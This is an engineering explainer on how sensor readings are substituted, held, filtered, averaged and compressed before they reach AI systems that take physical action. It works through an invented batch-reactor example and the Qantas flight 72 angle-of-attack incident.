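# How altered and inferred sensor values affect AI systems that take physical action

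## What a sensor value is and how it reaches an AI system

A sensor value is a number that stands for a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a pressure or a distance, at a particular place and time. AI systems that take physical action rely on such numbers when they open a valve, steer a car, move a robot's arm or set the rate of a medical pump. A chain of devices and programs links the quantity to the system's decision, and most of them change the number. They may replace it, smooth it, combine it with others or, when nothing measured the quantity directly, calculate it from other measurements. These changes usually serve a good purpose, but they matter because the AI system often receives the number with no record of them and may then take an action that nobody can reverse.

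By 2026, AI systems that take physical action work in several fields. Learned controllers, which are control programs whose rules come from training on data rather than from an engineer's equations, run industrial equipment such as data-centre cooling. Google's cooling system is the best-known case. Robotaxis drive using a picture of the street that software assembles from cameras and other sensors, and humanoid robots balance using estimates of their own joint angles and contact forces. Insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin, though most still use conventional control algorithms. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so the blood glucose figure is an estimate.

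*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error early in the chain led a robotaxi in San Francisco to drag a pedestrian along the street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planning software, acting on that classification, pulled the car over when it should have kept it still. A second survey, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), lists sensor drift and outdated estimates among the faults that can turn an acceptable plan into unsafe movement.

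### From the sensing element to the model

Suppose the liquid in a chemical reactor is at 185 °C and a platinum resistance thermometer sits in it. The thermometer contains a length of platinum whose electrical resistance rises as it warms, and the temperature is calculated from that resistance. At 185 °C, a standard thermometer of this kind has a resistance of about 170.3 ohms. Control Global's *Calculation of measured values*, a piece in a trade magazine for process engineers, gives two more examples of indirect measurement: a level gauge may sense a difference in pressure, and a composition analyser may sense near-infrared light. The thermometer's resistance also depends on the temperature of the platinum, which matches the liquid's only after heat has passed through the thermowell, the closed metal sleeve that protects the thermometer.

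The transmitter, a small electronic unit close to the sensor, turns the resistance into a temperature and sends it on. One industrial model, described in Emerson's manual *Rosemount 3144P Temperature Transmitter with Rosemount X-well Technology* (2024), leaves the factory with a standard curve in its memory that relates resistance to temperature. A technician can shift or tilt this curve (Emerson calls this a trim) or load one that fits the individual thermometer. At 150 °C, Emerson puts the combined error of thermometer and transmitter at ±1.05 °C with the standard curve and ±0.21 °C with the matched one. The same 170.3 ohms can therefore produce readings about a degree apart, depending on which curve the transmitter holds.

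The same unit also removes interference at the mains frequency, subtracts stray voltages of up to 12 millivolts, and by default checks whether a loose wire caused any jump larger than 0.2 per cent of the sensor's limits. It then damps the result, which smooths out rapid changes but makes the output lag behind the input. The default damping is 5 seconds and the maximum is 32. If the damping works as an ordinary first-order lag, a temperature that climbs steadily by 12 °C a minute (0.2 °C a second) reads 1 °C low at the default setting. With two thermometers attached, the transmitter can send their average instead of either reading.

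Many industrial plants still send a sensor's reading to the controller as an electric current, with 4 milliamperes representing the bottom of the sensor's range and 20 milliamperes the top. If the range is 0 to 200 °C, a reading of 185 °C is sent as 18.8 milliamperes.

The controller is the industrial computer that runs the plant's control loops. Its input card samples the current and turns it into a whole number, which on a 16-bit card with 65,536 steps is about 60,620. Each step is 0.003 °C wide, and even a 12-bit card, with 4,096 steps, resolves 0.05 °C. Mike Glass, an instrumentation trainer interviewed in Control Global's *Data integrity series*, says process plants rarely notice a problem with resolution at 16 bits or more. He worries more about arithmetic. Older controllers, and the small ones that come with compressors and other auxiliary equipment, often calculate in whole numbers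 and drop the fractions, so adding 1.5 four times gives 4 instead of 6. A 16-bit total that passes 32,767 wraps round to a negative number.

Sampling can distort the signal in ways that no later stage can repair. The card reads the signal at fixed intervals, say every 100 milliseconds, and noise that varies faster than this can appear in the samples as a slow pattern that isn't in the process. Engineers call this aliasing. Glass told Control Global in the opening interview of the series that a later filter can only smooth this false pattern, and that a filter slow enough to do so makes the reading lag behind the process. He added that people often assume the controller's "raw input" is the untouched signal, but it has already been smoothed somewhat, even with the damping at zero.

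Some conversions change the size of an error even though the original number can be fully recovered. For example, many flow meters measure a drop in pressure, and the flow is proportional to the square root of that drop. At full flow, a pressure error of 1 per cent of full scale shifts the flow reading by only half a per cent. When the pump is off and there is no flow, the same error produces a reading of 10 per cent of full flow.

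The main problem on the network is timing. To reduce traffic, a controller may send a value only when it has changed by more than a set margin, called the deadband, and until then the receiver keeps showing the old value. The timestamp may come from the control system, from the server that passes data between systems, or from the database at the far end. According to Control Global, people probably don't usually know which. On an offshore oil platform where Glass worked, some devices sent no timestamps, so the receiving system stamped their values on arrival, often hundreds or thousands of milliseconds late. When a turbine tripped there, other alarms followed within milliseconds of one another, and the mismatched timestamps made it very hard to establish what had caused what. Engineers who knew the typical lags could often work it out, but a model without that knowledge could easily learn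 to treat effects as causes.

An industrial plant then stores its readings over time in a database called a historian, which compresses them. The historian keeps a new point only when the signal has left a band around its expected course, and it draws straight lines between the points it kept. If a valve sticks and slips but the signal stays inside the band, the historian doesn't record the movement. A single spurious sample can enter the record twice, once as a jump and once as a reversal when the next normal value arrives. According to Glass, most historians later replace the detailed record with hourly or daily summaries. Even before compression, the historian may sample only about once a second, and Control Global reports cases where it missed a split-second reversal of flow through a compressor.

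After all these steps, the software may still label the values "raw". GE's *Querying Raw Data*, a documentation page for one such database, uses the word for values that remain after two rounds of compression, one in the program that collects the data and one in the archive. GE's *Raw Data Sampling Modes* confirms that a query for raw data does not return the discarded samples.

Finally, software prepares the model's inputs. A model usually needs one value per sensor at regular intervals, so the software places the readings on a common time grid, fills the gaps, converts units and often averages over a minute or more. According to ABB's *Time series*, the documentation of another historian, applications very often use such averages rather than single readings. An average lags behind when the temperature changes quickly. If the liquid heats at 12 °C a minute, an average over the last minute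 is 6 °C below the current temperature, and the transmitter's default damping lowers the value by another degree. The model then receives 178 °C for liquid at 185 °C, even though every device is working as configured.

A model also learns from one version of the signal and acts on another if it is trained on the historian's record but takes its inputs from the live controller. Glass's remedy for these problems is to map the data path from sensor to final use and record the update rate, damping, deadband, data type and timestamp source at every link. This is tedious, but it seems hard to replace for someone who has to judge whether a system is fit to act.

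### Original values and the four alterations

No number on this path is wholly raw. The first digital temperature already depends on a stored curve, a trim and a damping setting. Control Global's *When good data goes bad* (2021) makes the same point about sensor data in general, that what people call raw is already a manipulation of the sensor's input. Because no plant can supply wholly raw data, it is more useful to ask where a value came from and whether someone could work back from it to what the device sent.

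A working definition of an original value is therefore one that the sensing device itself produced at the stated time and that has changed since only through documented conversions that a later user can undo. The sensing device here means the sensing element and its transmitter together, since there is no number to preserve before the transmitter. A value converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit is still original, and so is one to which a flow meter has applied a square root, provided that the formula is on record. A one-minute average is not original, because countless different sets of readings could produce the same average. A repeated old reading is not original either, because the device produced it before the stated time. Strictly, rounding also makes a value non-original, since the lost digits cannot be recovered, but it seems reasonable to allow it where the rounding step is 0.003 °C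 and the thermometer may be off by a degree.

An original value can still be wrong, and it can be the result of a calculation, because the definition excludes only changes made outside the device. Emerson's transmitter, for instance, can estimate the temperature of the fluid inside a pipe from a sensor clamped to the outside, using the pipe's material, diameter and wall thickness. The estimate counts as original because nothing changes it after it leaves the transmitter. The device's settings should therefore be recorded with its values.

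Engineers alter values in four main ways.

- Substitution puts another value in the place of the sensor's reading, such as a default, a simulated figure, a value that a technician has forced, or a held value, which is the last accepted reading repeated because no newer one is available or trusted. It keeps a control loop running through a lost signal or a maintenance job.
- Filtering smooths readings over time or removes some of them, so that noise does not drive a valve back and forth until it wears out.
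- Averaging merges several readings into one, from one sensor or from many, because errors that have nothing to do with each other partly cancel.
- Inference estimates a quantity from other data, either to fill a gap (an imputed value) or because no instrument measures the quantity itself quickly or cheaply enough (a soft sensor, which is a model that does an instrument's job).

Filtering, averaging and inferring values can overlap. A moving average over the last minute is both a filter and an average, and a data historian that draws a straight line between two stored points infers every value in between. A quality flag is a code that travels with a value and marks it as good, uncertain or bad. It can reveal some of these alterations if the sender sets it and the receiver keeps it.

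### Errors in the reading and errors that come later

An unaltered reading also differs from the true value. The standard vocabulary of measurement, JCGM (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value. During calibration the reference value is available, so the error is known. In a working reactor the true temperature is unknowable, so engineers instead state a standard uncertainty, which is the expected spread of the error expressed as a standard deviation. In JCGM's terms, a full measurement result generally consists of the number and its uncertainty, but the data that reaches a model often includes only the number.

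Random error varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. Averaging reduces it, so the average of 100 readings with unrelated random errors has a tenth of the spread of a single reading. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, and averaging doesn't remove it. If a thermometer reads 0.5 °C high, the average of a million readings will still be 0.5 °C high, but someone who knows the size of the error can subtract it. JCGM reserves the word "bias" for an estimate of systematic error, though engineers commonly use it to mean the error itself.

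Shared error is an error that several sensors have in common. Suppose a workshop calibrates three thermometers against one reference that is off by 0.5 °C. All three will have the same error when they are installed in a reactor, so averaging their readings won't reduce it and comparing them won't reveal it. Extra sensors therefore add less safety than their number suggests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes this point about spare components in general, which may depend on the same software, communication link, calibration or power supply.

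All these errors arise during measurement, but a correct reading can also be corrupted afterwards, and the two kinds of error may look the same at the receiving end. Control Global's *Measurement Attenuation and Deception Tips* describes a new plant that performed horribly even though its temperature trends were remarkably smooth. When someone removed one of the thermometers, there was sand in the tip of its thermowell, the sleeve that holds it. The construction crew had installed the thermowells open before the pipes were sandblasted. Because the fault was at the sensor, no later processing of the data could have recovered the temperature.

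Glass told Control Global about an offshore separator, a vessel that splits oil, gas and water, where the trend was just as smooth and the sensor was healthy. Heavy seas made the liquid slosh, which kept setting off the level alarms. A technician stopped the alarms by setting the transmitter's damping to its maximum, 60 seconds. The level kept swinging to dangerous highs and lows, but the safety system could no longer detect them. After talking to Glass, the technician had the setting changed back at once, but Glass says he has seen the same mistake at several other sites, even on dedicated safety instruments.

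Analysis of the smooth trends alone probably could not have told these two plants apart, yet they need different remedies. Someone with tools has to deal with the sand, while correcting the damping setting restores the signal immediately. As for which cause to suspect first, the third part of Control Global's *Data integrity series* states that problems with sensing elements and their installation cause far more error in modern plants than transmitter calibration does. The separator also shows a weakness in the working definition. Because the damping took place inside the transmitter, the smooth level reading counted as an original value even though it was dangerous.

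### A reactor with three thermometers

The running example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A learned controller runs a batch reactor, a vessel that makes one load of product at a time. Raw material flows in through a feed and gives off heat as it reacts. The reaction runs away above 190 °C. Heat speeds it up, the faster reaction releases more heat, and the cooling can no longer keep up.

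Three thermometers measure the temperature. Each has a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C, which comes from two sources. One is an error of 0.8 °C that is independent from thermometer to thermometer. The other is a calibration error of 0.6 °C that all three share. Unrelated errors combine by their squares, so that

0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00,

and the square root of 1.00 gives the 1.0 °C.

The controller can continue as it is, reduce the feed, or quench the reaction. Costs are measured relative to the value of one batch. Reducing the feed slows the reaction and costs 0.05 in lost production, and the controller can undo it a few minutes later. Quenching floods the vessel with something that stops the reaction permanently, which ruins the batch and so costs 1. A runaway costs 100.

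Quenching is an irreversible action, meaning that if it proves mistaken, nobody can undo its effects in time or without unacceptable loss. But if the liquid is really at 191 °C, continuing leads to the only outcome worse than quenching, even though it looks like taking no action. The reactor has a safe state if the operator accepts the loss. A robot may not have one, because an immediate stop can itself be hazardous while the robot is balancing or bearing a load, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out.

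Suppose the controller's three inputs are all 187 °C. The same numbers could come from three fresh measurements, or from one fresh measurement and two values held from ten minutes ago, when the reactor was cooler or hotter than it is now.

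## Readings that have been replaced by another value

Most control programs need a number at every step, so when a reading goes missing, some device or program between the sensor and the control program usually substitutes another value. A thermometer that has stopped reporting can therefore still appear to supply a temperature. A working sensor can also substitute a value, because when the quantity it measures leaves its range, it reports the end of the range instead. Every kind of substitution has legitimate uses, but some substituted values stay usable far longer than others, and it is rarely possible to tell from the number alone which kind a model has received.

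### Held values

Holding the last reading is often the best choice for a short gap. Temperatures and levels rarely jump, so a reading from half a second ago is a better estimate than a constant chosen in advance. Holding the reading also keeps the valve from jerking each time the network loses a message. The input card, the data server, the control program and the software that prepares the model's inputs can all hold a value, and two of them may do so one after the other.

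Suppose the link to the reactor's thermometer fails at 182 °C while the liquid is heating by 0.5 °C a second, and the screen keeps showing the last reading. After 2 seconds the held value is 1 °C too low, an error as large as the thermometer's standard uncertainty. After 16 seconds the liquid reaches 190 °C and the reaction runs away. After 30 seconds the liquid is at 197 °C, 15 °C above the value on the screen.

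A model that receives only the number has no sign that the temperature reading is being held. The value is plausible and 8 °C below the limit, and any rate of change that the software calculates from it is zero. A controller that has learned to raise production when the temperature is steady might increase the feed, which would heat the reactor further. The last digits of a live reading normally fluctuate, unlike those of a held reading, but heavy damping or a wide deadband can also keep a live reading constant. If the sender transmits only changes, a lack of updates may mean that the temperature hasn't changed or that a cable has come loose. The receiver can distinguish these cases only if the sender also transmits a regular signal to confirm that the link is working.

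A held value therefore needs an age limit. Let *x* be the held value, *L* the limit that the process must not cross and *r* the fastest plausible rate of change towards it. After *t* seconds the true value could be as high as *x* + *rt*. The controller also needs some time *d* for its response to take effect, and a margin *m* for the error that the reading already had. The greatest safe age is then

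(*L* − *x* − *m*) / *r* − *d*.

With a margin of 2 °C and a response time of 4 seconds, the longest safe hold for the reactor is (190 − 182 − 2) / 0.5 − 4 = 8 seconds. If the link had failed at 170 °C, it would have been 32 seconds. At 187 °C the formula gives −2 seconds, so no hold is safe and the controller has to respond as soon as it loses the signal. The software must therefore either use a single timeout short enough for the worst conditions or recalculate the timeout as the process approaches its temperature limit.

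The heating rate has to be the fastest plausible one. If an engineer uses the reactor's usual rate of 0.2 °C a second, the time limit at 182 °C becomes 26 seconds, and a liquid heating at 0.5 °C a second would reach 195 °C in that time. The data historian is a poor source for the fastest rate, because it may contain no serious excursion and its averages would have flattened one. It is safer to calculate the rate at full feed with the cooling lost. If the reaction speeds up as it heats, the relevant rate is the one near the temperature limit.

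The value's age also has to be counted from the moment of measurement. The transmitter's default damping of 5 seconds makes the reading lag by 2.5 °C at this rate of heating, so the value is in effect 5 seconds old before the link fails, and only 3 of the 8 seconds remain. Under OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, a server may keep supplying the last good value after losing contact with the source. According to OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*, the server's timestamp then gives the time of its last check on the connection, and the time at which the value was last known to be true is no longer available. A receiver that compares this timestamp with the current time could treat a very old value as fresh. It is better for the receiver to measure the age with its own clock, starting from the last live reading.

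### Forced, default, simulated and clamped values

To replace a thermometer without stopping the plant, a technician can disconnect the input in software and type in a value, which engineers call forcing. This is legitimate while someone watches the process by other means, but only until the job ends or the process moves away from the state for which the technician chose the value. No formula gives the time when that happens. The usual danger is that someone forgets to remove the force, and a reading of 180.0 °C may then stay in place for weeks. It looks like a held value, though it may be unusually round, and in OPC UA it carries a "good" code. If engineers later train a model on records from that period, the model may learn that the feed has no effect on the temperature.

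A fail-safe default is a value that the control program substitutes for the reading when it detects a fault. An engineer chooses it in advance so that the normal response to it is the safe one. In the reactor, a default of 250 °C would make a simple high-temperature trip quench the reaction. The default doesn't become outdated, because it isn't an estimate of the temperature, and it can stay in place for as long as the plant can tolerate the response.

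Whether a default of 250 °C is safe depends on what uses it. A conventional trip responds to that value in one known way, but a learned controller that had no such temperature in its training data may respond differently. A default of zero is worse, because 0 °C is a valid temperature and the controller may treat the reactor as cold and in need of more feed. On a trend, a default appears as a sudden jump to a constant, but the jump isn't visible if the default is close to the normal operating temperature. A restart can cause a similar problem, because a variable holds its initial value until the first reading arrives.

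Simulated values are harder still to recognise. Engineers use them to test a control program before the plant exists, or to train operators, and this is harmless as long as the program's outputs can't move real equipment. Once the program controls real valves, it should not use a simulated value even briefly. A good simulation includes noise and slow trends, and it responds to the controller's commands much as a reactor would. A model left connected to the simulation by mistake would therefore not detect the error, even if it changed the feed slightly and checked that the temperature responded. A recording that someone plays back, by mistake or to deceive, can look equally genuine. An independent thermometer in the real vessel would reveal the difference.

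Clamping replaces a value beyond the end of a sensor's range with the value at the end. If a thermometer's range is 0 to 200 °C, the sensor, the transmitter or the input card may report 200 °C for a liquid at 200, 230 or 300 °C. As long as the reading is live, it still shows that the temperature is at least 200 °C. Errors arise when later software treats "at least 200" as "200". The calculated rate of change falls to zero just when the temperature may be climbing fastest, and three clamped thermometers agree perfectly. A rotation sensor stuck at its maximum contributed to the crash of the European lander Schiaparelli on Mars in 2016.

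Clamping can also erase a fault report. Many transmitters signal an internal failure by sending a current outside the normal 4 to 20 milliamperes. Suppose a broken wire causes the reactor's transmitter to send 21 milliamperes, which corresponds to 212.5 °C on its scale. An input card that clamps its result to the range would report an ordinary reading of 200 °C, and the controller might ruin the batch by acting on it.

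### Qantas flight 72

An age limit on held values does not guarantee safety, even though the true value can't change much over a short enough time. The flight computers of the Airbus A330 had a limit of 1.2 seconds, which failed to prevent an accident on 7 October 2008.

Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 303 passengers and 12 crew, when its nose dropped abruptly. The movement threw almost every unrestrained person to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and 9 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds before climbing back. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less sharply. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after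 the first drop.

After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced both drops to false values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down.

Three separate units each supplied the computers with an angle of attack. For most quantities the computers used the middle one of the three values, which keeps a single wrong value from doing harm. They couldn't safely do this for the angle of attack, because one sensor sat on the left of the fuselage and the other two sat close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. On a test flight in December 1991, the computers did reject a correct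 left-hand value because the two on the right were temporarily wrong. Airbus then redesigned the calculation and added the hold. The new version worked as follows:

1. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change.
2. They compared all three values 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
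3. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than 1 second, they rejected the unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without first checking it against unit 3, and without limiting the change.

Airbus had chosen 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest time the aircraft could use a remembered angle in dynamic manoeuvres. For the same reason, the computers had to read a live value before they could start another hold. The reactor's age limit was based on the same reasoning.

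Two minutes before the first drop, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, of 50.6° when the true angle was about 2.3°. One spike started a hold and ended within a second, so the computers didn't reject the unit. Another was present when the hold ran out, 1.2 seconds after the first spike began. The computers averaged 50.6° with the correct 2.3° from unit 2, got about 26°, and made a strong nose-down correction, moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10°.

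Two of the safeguards, the limit on the rate of change and the averaging, made the spike's effect worse. The limit didn't apply to the jump up to 26° but did apply to the return, so the false angle faded slowly after the spike had gone. In Airbus's simulations, a spike that lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold reproduced the recorded movement, and the correction overrode the captain for about 1.8 seconds. Averaging brought the spike into a believable range. If the averaged angle had been above 30°, the computers would have switched off one of the two corrections that moved the elevators, the one that accounted for 4 of the 10 degrees of movement.

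The spikes were probably substitutions too. The unit sent each value as 32 bits, some for the number and others for a label that identified the quantity. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably combined one quantity's value with another's label. The bit that adds 32,768 feet to an altitude adds 45° to an angle of attack, and the bit that adds 4,096 feet adds 5.625°. Together these two bits make up 36,864 of the aircraft's 37,000 feet, and under the label for angle of attack they give 50.625°, exactly the value that the flight recorder stored at both drops. The evidence was stronger for Mach number, where 88 per cent of the spikes matched the altitude at the time, than for angle of attack, where some later spikes didn't match.

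The error apparently entered after the unit checked that its values were within range but before it added the bit that receivers use to detect transmission errors, so neither check caught it. The unit sent the false angles as valid. Investigators never found the exact mechanism, and the unit passed its tests afterwards.

Keeping a substitution brief limits how far the held value can drift from the truth, but it doesn't make the next reading more reliable. The held value did no harm. It was about 2.3° for the whole 1.2 seconds, and unit 2 still read 2.3° at the end. The computers filtered out nearly all the other spikes on the flight, and when the same unit produced spikes for half an hour in 2006, nobody reported any effect on the aircraft's path. The harm came when the computers returned to live data without checking it. A shorter hold with the same return would have been just as vulnerable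 to a second spike, but at a different interval after the first.

A long record of safe operation hadn't revealed the flaw either. The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate met the certification guidance for a hazard of that severity, and the investigators thought a worse outcome very unlikely. But the record mainly reflected the rarity of the triggering fault, which the units had experienced three times in over 128 million hours of operation. A plant network with a loose connector could plausibly produce two bad readings at a harmful interval much more often. The investigators believed that designers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in every mode of the calculation, especially in the transitions between modes.

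According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus's redesign kept the average of units 1 and 2 but removed the 1.2-second hold. The new software adds checks that the three values are consistent, monitors each value for oscillation, and rejects the faulty unit's air data for the rest of the flight. While Airbus was preparing the software, it told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault.

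A designer who keeps the hold can still use two of these ideas. After a hold, the reactor's software should compare the first live reading with the other thermometers before acting on it, especially before quenching. It should count interruptions as well as time them. If a thermometer drops out for one second every three seconds, the held reading never exceeds its age limit, but the thermometer is probably faulty and shouldn't control the feed.

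### Hold, default, switch or send no value

When a reading fails, the designer can have the software hold the last value, insert a default, switch to another sensor or report that no value is available. Holding the last value is suitable for gaps shorter than the age limit, provided the software checks the first new reading after the gap. There is little reason to hold it for longer.

A default value is simple and predictable, but it can be expensive. If the reactor's link drops out for a few seconds and the default of 250 °C triggers a quench, the plant loses a batch, which costs as much as reducing the feed twenty times. Defining a default action and leaving the temperature blank is often clearer. An engineer can read and test the rule "Reduce the feed when the temperature is missing", but if the model receives a false temperature, its action depends on whatever it has learned.

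Switching to another sensor keeps a real measurement in use, and on flight 72 unit 3 was working throughout. In the reactor, the readings of two thermometers typically differ by 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1 °C, because of their independent errors. If the input switches from one to the other within a second, the controller may calculate a rise of 1.1 °C a second, twice the fastest real rate in the example. The software should therefore blend the two readings over several seconds or signal to the controller that the source has changed. Switching does not help if all three thermometers share the failed link, and it does not correct the calibration error of 0.6 °C that they share.

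Sending no value misleads the receiver least, and OPC UA supports it. OPC Foundation's *StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server with no known value to return an empty value. The standard also doesn't let a server send a number marked "bad", so an older device code for "bad, last known value" becomes "uncertain" in OPC UA, with the old reading attached. A receiver that rejects only bad values will accept that old reading.

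Many learned models can't take an empty input, so a program earlier in the chain fills the gap with a zero, an old reading or an estimate from other data. The sender avoided substituting a value, but one is substituted anyway, further from anyone who knew about the fault. For "no value" to work, the designer has to decide what the controller does when it receives one. In the reactor, the software could hold a lost reading for the 3 seconds that remain at 182 °C, then switch to a thermometer on a working link if there is one, and otherwise report no value and reduce the feed. At 187 °C it would have to skip the hold.

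## Filters and the rejection of unlikely readings

Software rarely passes readings on unchanged, even when all of them arrive. Bubbles in the liquid, electrical interference and corrupted messages all change the readings for reasons unrelated to the reactor's temperature. A filter separates this noise from real events by assuming how far or how fast the true value can move, so it treats a real event that breaks the assumption as noise.

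### Low-pass and median filters

The most common filter is the first-order low-pass filter, which is also the usual calculation behind a transmitter's damping. At each step it moves its output part of the way towards the newest reading. If *x* is the reading and *y* the output, then

new *y* = old *y* + *a* (*x* − old *y*), where *a* = Δ*t* / (*τ* + Δ*t*).

Δ*t* is the time between readings, and *τ*, the time constant, sets how slowly the output follows the readings. With one reading a second and a time constant of 20 seconds, *a* is 1/21, so a reading 21 °C above the output raises it by 1 °C. Noise that varies randomly from second to second shrinks to about 16 per cent of its original size, but a constant calibration error passes through unchanged.

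But the filter also makes the output lag behind the temperature. When the temperature rises steadily at a rate *r*, the output eventually rises at the same rate but stays *r* × *τ* below the temperature. At 0.5 °C a second, that is 10 °C, so the output is 180 °C when the liquid reaches the 190 °C limit. The output crosses the limit 20 seconds late, when the liquid is at 200 °C. The full lag takes about a minute to develop. If the heating starts from a steady 182 °C, the output is 184.5 °C when the liquid reaches the limit, and it crosses the limit 16 seconds late.

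A time constant of 5 seconds would cut the lag to 2.5 °C but leave 30 per cent of the noise. The lag is proportional to the time constant, while the noise is inversely proportional only to its square root, so each further reduction in noise adds more lag than the last. The lags of successive filters also add up, so the transmitter's default damping and a 20-second filter in the controller together make the reading 12.5 °C low.

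In principle, anyone who knows the time constant can undo this filter. In the example, the latest reading is 21 times the new output minus 20 times the previous one. A filtered value could therefore still count as original under the working definition. In practice, recovering the reading works only if the system kept every output with enough digits. If it rounded the outputs to 0.1 °C, the recovered reading may be wrong by 2 °C.

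A median filter sorts the last few readings and outputs the middle one. If the last five are 182.0, 182.5, 250.0, 183.5 and 184.0 °C, the output is 183.5 °C, and it would be the same however far the false 250 was above the others. The 20-second low-pass filter would have jumped by about 3 °C and taken a minute to recover. A median of five tolerates two false readings of any size. When the temperature rises steadily, it lags by only two readings, or 1 °C at this rate of heating.

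A filter that rejects out-of-line readings also completely removes real events that last only one or two readings. Bristol points out in *Data compression for display and storage*, a patent for a way of storing process data, that removing points that are out of line with their neighbours eliminates real spikes as well as noise. This hardly matters for the temperature of a large vessel, which can't rise and fall by several degrees in two seconds, but a two-reading spike in the contact force on a robot's hand may be a collision.

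### Deadbands and historian compression

A deadband holds back changes smaller than a set margin. While the link works, this keeps the receiver's value within that margin of the reading, however fast the temperature changes. But slow changes arrive as steps. With a margin of 1 °C and a rise of 0.1 °C a second, the receiver's value stays constant for about ten seconds and then jumps by a degree. Any rate of change the receiver calculates is either zero or far too high, and an oscillation smaller than the margin disappears.

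Historians often compress their data with a more elaborate rule, the swinging-door algorithm. AVEVA's *Compression testing*, the documentation of one such database, describes the procedure:

1. From the last stored point, the software draws two lines towards the latest reading. One passes above it and the other below it, each at a distance equal to the permitted deviation.
2. When another reading arrives, the software checks whether a straight line from the stored point to that reading would run between the two.
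3. If it would, the software discards the previous reading and redraws the two lines around the new one. They can only move closer together.
4. If it would not, the software stores the previous reading and starts again from there.

Suppose the permitted deviation is 1 °C, the last stored point is 182.0 °C, and readings of 182.6, 182.1 and 185.0 °C follow at ten-second intervals. A line from the stored point to 182.1 passes within 1 °C of 182.6, so the software discards 182.6. A line from the stored point to 185.0 misses 182.1 by more than 1 °C, so the software stores 182.1. A user who later asks for the temperature ten seconds after the first point gets 182.05 °C, which the software interpolated and the thermometer never reported.

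The rule keeps each error below 1 °C, but the errors form a pattern. In *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) used a swinging-door algorithm to compress three uncompressed flow records from BP to different degrees, then reconstructed them. Each record covered nearly three hours at ten-second intervals. The reconstructed records varied less than the originals and had slightly different averages. At tenfold compression, the reconstruction missed some of the swings in a flow that oscillated about every 20 readings. Beyond threefold compression, two linear signals began to look non-linear. Engineers use non-linearity to find sticking valves, so a maintenance crew might inspect healthy ones.

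Thornhill and colleagues suggest using archived data only if it was compressed threefold or less, and then with caution. In an archive from Celanese Canada, the data historian had permanently discarded readings to compress the data. Only 5 of the 21 signals were within the threefold limit, and one had been compressed about 94-fold.

Their test for compression is simple enough to run on any training set. It counts the points where the previous value plus the next value minus twice the current one is zero, as it is on a straight line. In a redrawn record this is true everywhere except where two lines meet, so the count shows how many values are interpolated. The test needs data at the original sampling interval. If the historian stored 5 of 120 ten-second readings, the compression is 24-fold, but exporting the record at one-minute intervals makes it appear only fourfold.

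Interpolation is also a bigger problem for a learned model than for an engineer reading a chart. Suppose a reactor stays at 182 °C for ten minutes and then jumps to 188 °C. A historian with a plain deadband stores only the first 182 and the 188, so the redrawn line climbs steadily between them. The record then shows 185 °C five minutes before the jump, and a model trained on it may learn to predict upsets from a warning that will never appear in live data. GE's *Spike Logic* calls the points on such a line "false values" and describes a setting that stores an extra 182 just before the jump. The swinging-door algorithm normally keeps that point even without the setting.

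### The Kalman filter and its gate

A Kalman filter compares each reading with a forecast. It is standard in navigation, where, as Cantone and Chirkis (2019), in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, explain, it combines the previous estimate, a model of the system and new measurements, while accounting for the noise and errors of the instruments. For a single temperature it has three steps:

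1. Predict. The model calculates what the temperature should be now. Because the model is imperfect, the filter also adds something to the variance of its estimate, which is the square of the standard uncertainty. Call the result *P*.
2. Compare. The filter subtracts the prediction from the reading to get the residual. If the sensor's variance is *R*, the residual should have a variance of *P* + *R*.
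3. Correct. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by the fraction *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) of the residual, and reduces its variance to (1 − *K*) × *P*.

Suppose the prediction is 182 °C, the reading is 184 °C, and both have a standard uncertainty of 1.0 °C. *K* is then one half, the new estimate is 183 °C, and its standard uncertainty falls to 0.7 °C.

If the model includes the heating rate, the filter can follow a steady rise without lag. With a model built for a constant temperature, *K* settles at a fixed value and the formula becomes that of the low-pass filter, including its lag. The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated from one reading to the next. The reactor's calibration error of 0.6 °C never changes, so a filter that treats it as noise soon underestimates the uncertainty in its result.

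Many Kalman filters also have a gate, which rejects readings too far from the prediction. A common limit is three times the expected spread of the residual. In the example, the spread is √(1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.4 °C, so the filter accepts readings within 4.2 °C of the prediction, from 177.8 to 186.2 °C. Without the gate, a single false reading of 250 °C would raise the estimate to 216 °C, and the controller would probably ruin a healthy batch. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gate rejects only about one good reading in 370.

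Now suppose an unusually reactive load of raw material heats the liquid to 190 °C between two readings. The residual is 8 °C, so the gate rejects a correct reading. According to the filter's statistics, a residual that large should occur only about once in 65 million readings, but that figure assumes the model is correct. A large residual means that either the reading or the prediction is wrong, and its size doesn't indicate which. A designer who adds a gate is assuming that sensor faults are more common than events the model doesn't account for.

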